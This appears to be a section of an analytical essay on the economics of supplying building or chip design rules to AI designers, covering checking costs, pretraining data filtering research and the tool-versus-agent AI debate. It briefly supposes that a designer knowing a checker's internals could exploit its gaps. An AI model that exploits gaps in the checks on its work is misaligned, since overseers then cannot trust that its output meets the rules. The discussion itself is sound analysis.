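How much a developer saves by giving the designer the rules depends mainly on how long each check takes, whether fixing one violation can cause another, and how much detail the checker gives about a failure. The table combines these factors for two kinds of design. The first is the English stair, where a random designer meets all four limits 9% of the time. The second has 500 rules, and the designer meets each one 95% of the time. Rules are "separate" if the designer can repair each part without disturbing the rest, and "coupled" otherwise.

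A saving is negligible if it amounts to seconds of computing, moderate if it avoids a cost or delay that customers might put up with, and decisive if few customers would accept the alternative.

| Time per check | Rules | Feedback | Checking time per accepted design | Saving from supplying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 4 | Verdict only | 1 second | Negligible |
| 0.1 seconds | 500, separate | Located violations | Under a second | Negligible |
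| 0.1 seconds | 500, separate | Verdict only | Over 400 years | Decisive |
| 0.1 seconds | 500, coupled | Located violations | Short, but some repairs never succeed | Moderate |
| 3 hours | 500, separate | Located violations | 9 hours | Moderate |
| 3 hours | 500, coupled | Located violations | Days or weeks | Probably decisive |
| 3 weeks | 4 | Located violations | 9 weeks | Moderate |
| 3 weeks | 4 | Verdict only | 33 weeks | Decisive |
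| 3 weeks | 500, coupled | Located violations | Months or years | Decisive |

The figures are based on the assumptions that a designer who receives only pass-or-fail verdicts learns nothing from them, and that three rounds are enough when the checker shows where the design breaks separate rules.

With a fast checking program and 500 separate rules, a report that locates the violations cuts the checking time from centuries to under a second, so the developer has little need to supply the rules. Locations help less when the rules are coupled, because a repair can break a rule that the report didn't mention. A designer that had all the rules should avoid some of those failures, but it is uncertain how many, because the chip experiments never compared the same agent with and without the rule deck.

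A designer that has the rules may also ignore them, as most of Vasileva's language models did once a prompt contained several constraints. This weakens the economic argument somewhat, but imperfect compliance can still bring most of the saving. Suppose a check costs $2,000 and a blind designer passes 7.7% of the time, so each accepted design costs about $26,000. If the rules raised the acceptance rate to 90%, the cost would fall to about $2,200. Raising it to only 30% would cut the cost to about $6,700, achieving about four-fifths of that saving.

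### Removing the waste without informing the designer

Developers can also put the rules somewhere else in the system. The four main options differ in how much waste they remove and in what the designer can learn from them:

| Option | Waste removed | What the designer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | Nearly all of it for limits on single values, little for rules that depend on the finished design | A little, from seeing its own altered output |
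| Legaliser | All of it for three simple chip rules, almost none in a test on Intel's 18A rules | Nothing, unless it later sees the corrected designs |
| Separate repair module | Much of it where violations are small and local, as in NVCell | Nothing, unless it later sees the repaired designs |
| Fast private pre-check | Most of the waiting, but not the failed attempts | The limits, sometimes within ten verdicts |

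A pre-check is the best remedy for a slow public office, because it catches most failures in seconds or days instead of weeks. It can also cover rules that a mask can't, since it examines the finished design. But it reveals the most about the rules, because the designer can submit any number of variations.

A developer who uses a mask, a legaliser or a pre-check already has the rules in writing, so sharing them with the designer takes almost no extra work, but the developer also has less to gain from it. For example, if a legaliser already makes every chip pattern legal, the firm gains very little by telling the diffusion model the minimum spacing.

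Developers have the strongest incentive to supply the rules that these programs handle badly, such as those that link distant parts of a building or require judgement. These rules are also the hardest to program, but a language model can read them as written.

### A few cents for a chapter of code

Pasting a building code into a prompt avoids most of the cost of preparing the rules. If the relevant chapter is 30,000 tokens long and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens, including it adds 3 cents to the cost of each candidate. If each candidate previously cost 10 cents and each check costs a tenth of a cent, including the chapter breaks even when it raises the acceptance rate from 7.7% to about 10%. By comparison, the same firm needed about 42,000 designs to break even when preparing the rules cost $50,000.

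Customers probably add to the pressure. An architect who asks for a stair and gets 236 mm steps is likely to blame the software, even if it handled the timber and the loads well. A competitor can avoid that complaint by supplying the rules, for a few cents per design. Customers can also paste in the building code themselves, and an agent told to get a plan approved could look up the city's handout online. A developer who wants the designer to stay ignorant of the rules would have to prevent the pasting and block web searches.

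### Taking the regulations out of a language model

A stair generator written from scratch contains no regulations unless the programmer adds them. The training data of a general language model probably includes them, so a developer who wants a rule-blind model has to train it on data without them.

The closest evidence on what this requires comes from attempts to keep dangerous knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models after removing text about areas of biology with potential for misuse. A program flagged documents containing blocklisted terms, and a small classifier could then review them. The review used 0.83% as much computing as training. The strictest filter skipped this review and dropped every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on tests of the removed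 topics but no worse on unrelated tests.

Filtering is therefore cheap for a company that is training a model anyway. A company that would otherwise use an existing model has to pay for the training as well, and its model will probably be much less capable than the best ones. O'Brien and colleagues' models were not competitive even with other models of their size.

Dropping whole documents to remove a limit is crude, because the limit may take up only one line of a carpentry manual. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge token by token instead. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they dropped whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's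 knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, so removing building regulations might similarly weaken a designer's knowledge of structural engineering.

The filter also has to catch nearly everything. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents. In their own tests, even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering noticeably less effective. They warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

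*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that steers knowledge of the unwanted subject into a designated set of parameters, which developers can then remove. When some of the labels were wrong, this method removed more of the subject than filtering did, but it needed more computing to reach the same general performance. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that methods of this kind can produce two models, one with the knowledge and one without. A design firm could sell the model with the knowledge and keep the other for work where it wants the designer to be independent of the checker.

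### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted further training on the removed topics for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. But Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of a short novel, to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

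Part of this gap probably comes from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, whereas a model can get better at predicting articles partly by picking up their style. Besides filtering, Glarou and Jaggi adjusted the model every 50 training steps to make it worse at predicting medical text. Relearning then took about 20 times as many tokens, and the model's general performance fell slightly.

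Maiwald and colleagues found that further training costing about $80 in computing could restore what filtering had removed from protein models, even in the largest model they tested. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured may not come from missing knowledge at all.

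Those researchers were mainly worried about outsiders who deliberately retrain a model, but a building designer can learn the regulations without any attack. Training it on rejections can teach it the limits, and pasting the building code into its prompt supplies them immediately. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions on the removed topics well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. *Position* (2026), which examines how censors could use such methods, calls filtering the intervention that takes the most effort, but also says that a filtered model can still get the information through later training or the prompt.

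Filtering may also reduce a designer's explicit knowledge of the rules more than its compliance with them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Boise's 196 mm limit is a precise fact, but drawing steps of roughly legal height is more like a tendency, because a model can learn it from any description of an ordinary staircase. A filtered designer might therefore be unable to state the limit and still draw mostly legal stairs, which would suit a developer who wants to withhold legal texts without causing many rejections. This is only a guess, because none of these experiments filtered regulations.

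### Reasons to keep the rules out

Because rules differ by city and change every few years, developers have good reason not to train them into a model. A model that has imperfectly learned several codes may apply Boise's limit in Grand Island, or a limit that the city has since replaced. But the developer can avoid this by putting the current local code in the prompt, where it is as easy to replace as the checker's copy. The variation in rules therefore gives developers little reason to build a designer that works without them.

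Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold the rules in chip design. A firm that has a factory's rule deck under contract may not be free to send it to an outside company that runs a language model. The firm could keep the deck and the checker on its own machines and send the designer only the results, but the designer could still work out many of the limits from those results. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can give the designer the whole deck.

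The value of an independent check is harder to assess, because a checker can be wrong in two ways. It can have a gap, which a designer that knows how the checker works might exploit. This is a reason to keep the designer ignorant. It can also contain a simple mistake, such as a limit of 260 mm instead of 220 mm. A designer that doesn't know the rule may then produce 250 mm steps without anyone noticing, while one that learned the rule from another source would keep to 220 mm or point out the disagreement. Simple mistakes may well be common, since language models that wrote chip-checking scripts got about a third of the rules wrong. Separately prepared copies of the rules would protect against such mistakes better than withholding the rules.

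Liability could encourage vendors either to supply the rules or to leave them out. A vendor that promises compliant designs risks claims when one fails, so it may prefer to leave compliance to the architect. But if someone fell on a stair that a public safety rule prohibits, a vendor that had deliberately withheld the rule would probably find that decision hard to defend. Selling the designer with a checker reduces this risk because the product as a whole then includes the rules.

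### Competing with less restricted systems

The published views on competitiveness mostly concern broader restrictions than withholding a building code. Hubinger, who described the science-only "STEM AI", says one of the biggest sticking points is how useful it would be compared with other AI systems. He expects that confining a system to science, engineering and mathematics could greatly limit its uses. But he also thinks protein folding or nanotechnology alone could bring enormous economic benefits, so such a system might be enough for a developer who mainly wants those. He leaves open how much it would cost to train one, because that depends on how hard technical problems are for machine learning compared with other tasks.

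By that standard, chip layout suits a science-only system much better than architecture does. A layout program needs only a circuit and some geometry, while an architect's software has to work from a family's reasons for wanting the kitchen near the garden. A model that can do this has already learned a good deal about people, so withholding the building code would do little to limit its knowledge of human affairs.

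Drexler is more optimistic about specialised systems. He argues that developers can best build broad abilities by combining narrow components, and that general-purpose agents offer no compelling advantage over this. He also argues that providing a capability from outside can limit what a system develops internally. If so, a designer with a good checking service would have less need to learn the code. Chip design partly supports him, since firms combine many specialised tools. But they give most of those tools some version of the rules, so specialisation doesn't by itself lead to designers that don't know the rules.

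Gwern Branwen makes the opposite case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives people information or advice, while an agent AI acts by itself. Branwen expects agents to win because customers want results more than advice, and because a system that can choose its own data, experiments and computations learns better. As the rest of a process speeds up, the remaining human step becomes the bottleneck. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, but expects the pressure towards agents to continue.

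The bottleneck argument also applies to building approval. Suppose a house takes two weeks to design and then goes through three rounds of review that take three weeks each. Avoiding one round shortens the project by 27%. If AI cuts the design work to an hour, avoiding one round shortens it by 33%. Faster design therefore makes each rejection matter more to the customer, which makes it more attractive to give the designer the rules.

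Branwen's argument about learning applies less well to knowledge of the rules. Agency helps with almost any task, but knowing the riser limit helps only with stairs, and a mask outside the agent can supply most of that benefit. The argument is more relevant in practice, because an agent that can search the web can find the rules. A developer who wants a rule-blind agent therefore has to restrict its actions as well as its training data, and would then face the pressure that Branwen describes.

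In *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz accepts much of this but still defends restricted systems. He proposes systems that are very capable in one domain and deliberately weak at things like persuasion. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a useful system that already fits. He also argues that a model for drug research needn't be trained on politics or society. But he thinks the largest AI companies aren't interested in systems that are safe because of their limits, and he lists the incentive to bend the rules among the main problems with tool AI.

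Another objection is that developers already train their general models on much of the internet, so hardly any widely used model resembles Hubinger's proposal. The filtering experiments show that the proposal is technically possible, but only in models far smaller than today's best. The small diffusion models that draw chip topologies are closer to the proposal and are useful, but they can't design a house.

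Mateusz suggests that governments could change the incentives by requiring specifications for high-risk uses of AI, including limits on what a system can do. For a design system, the requirement would have to cover prompts and search tools as well as training data. Otherwise, customers could supply the regulations through a prompt or a search tool.
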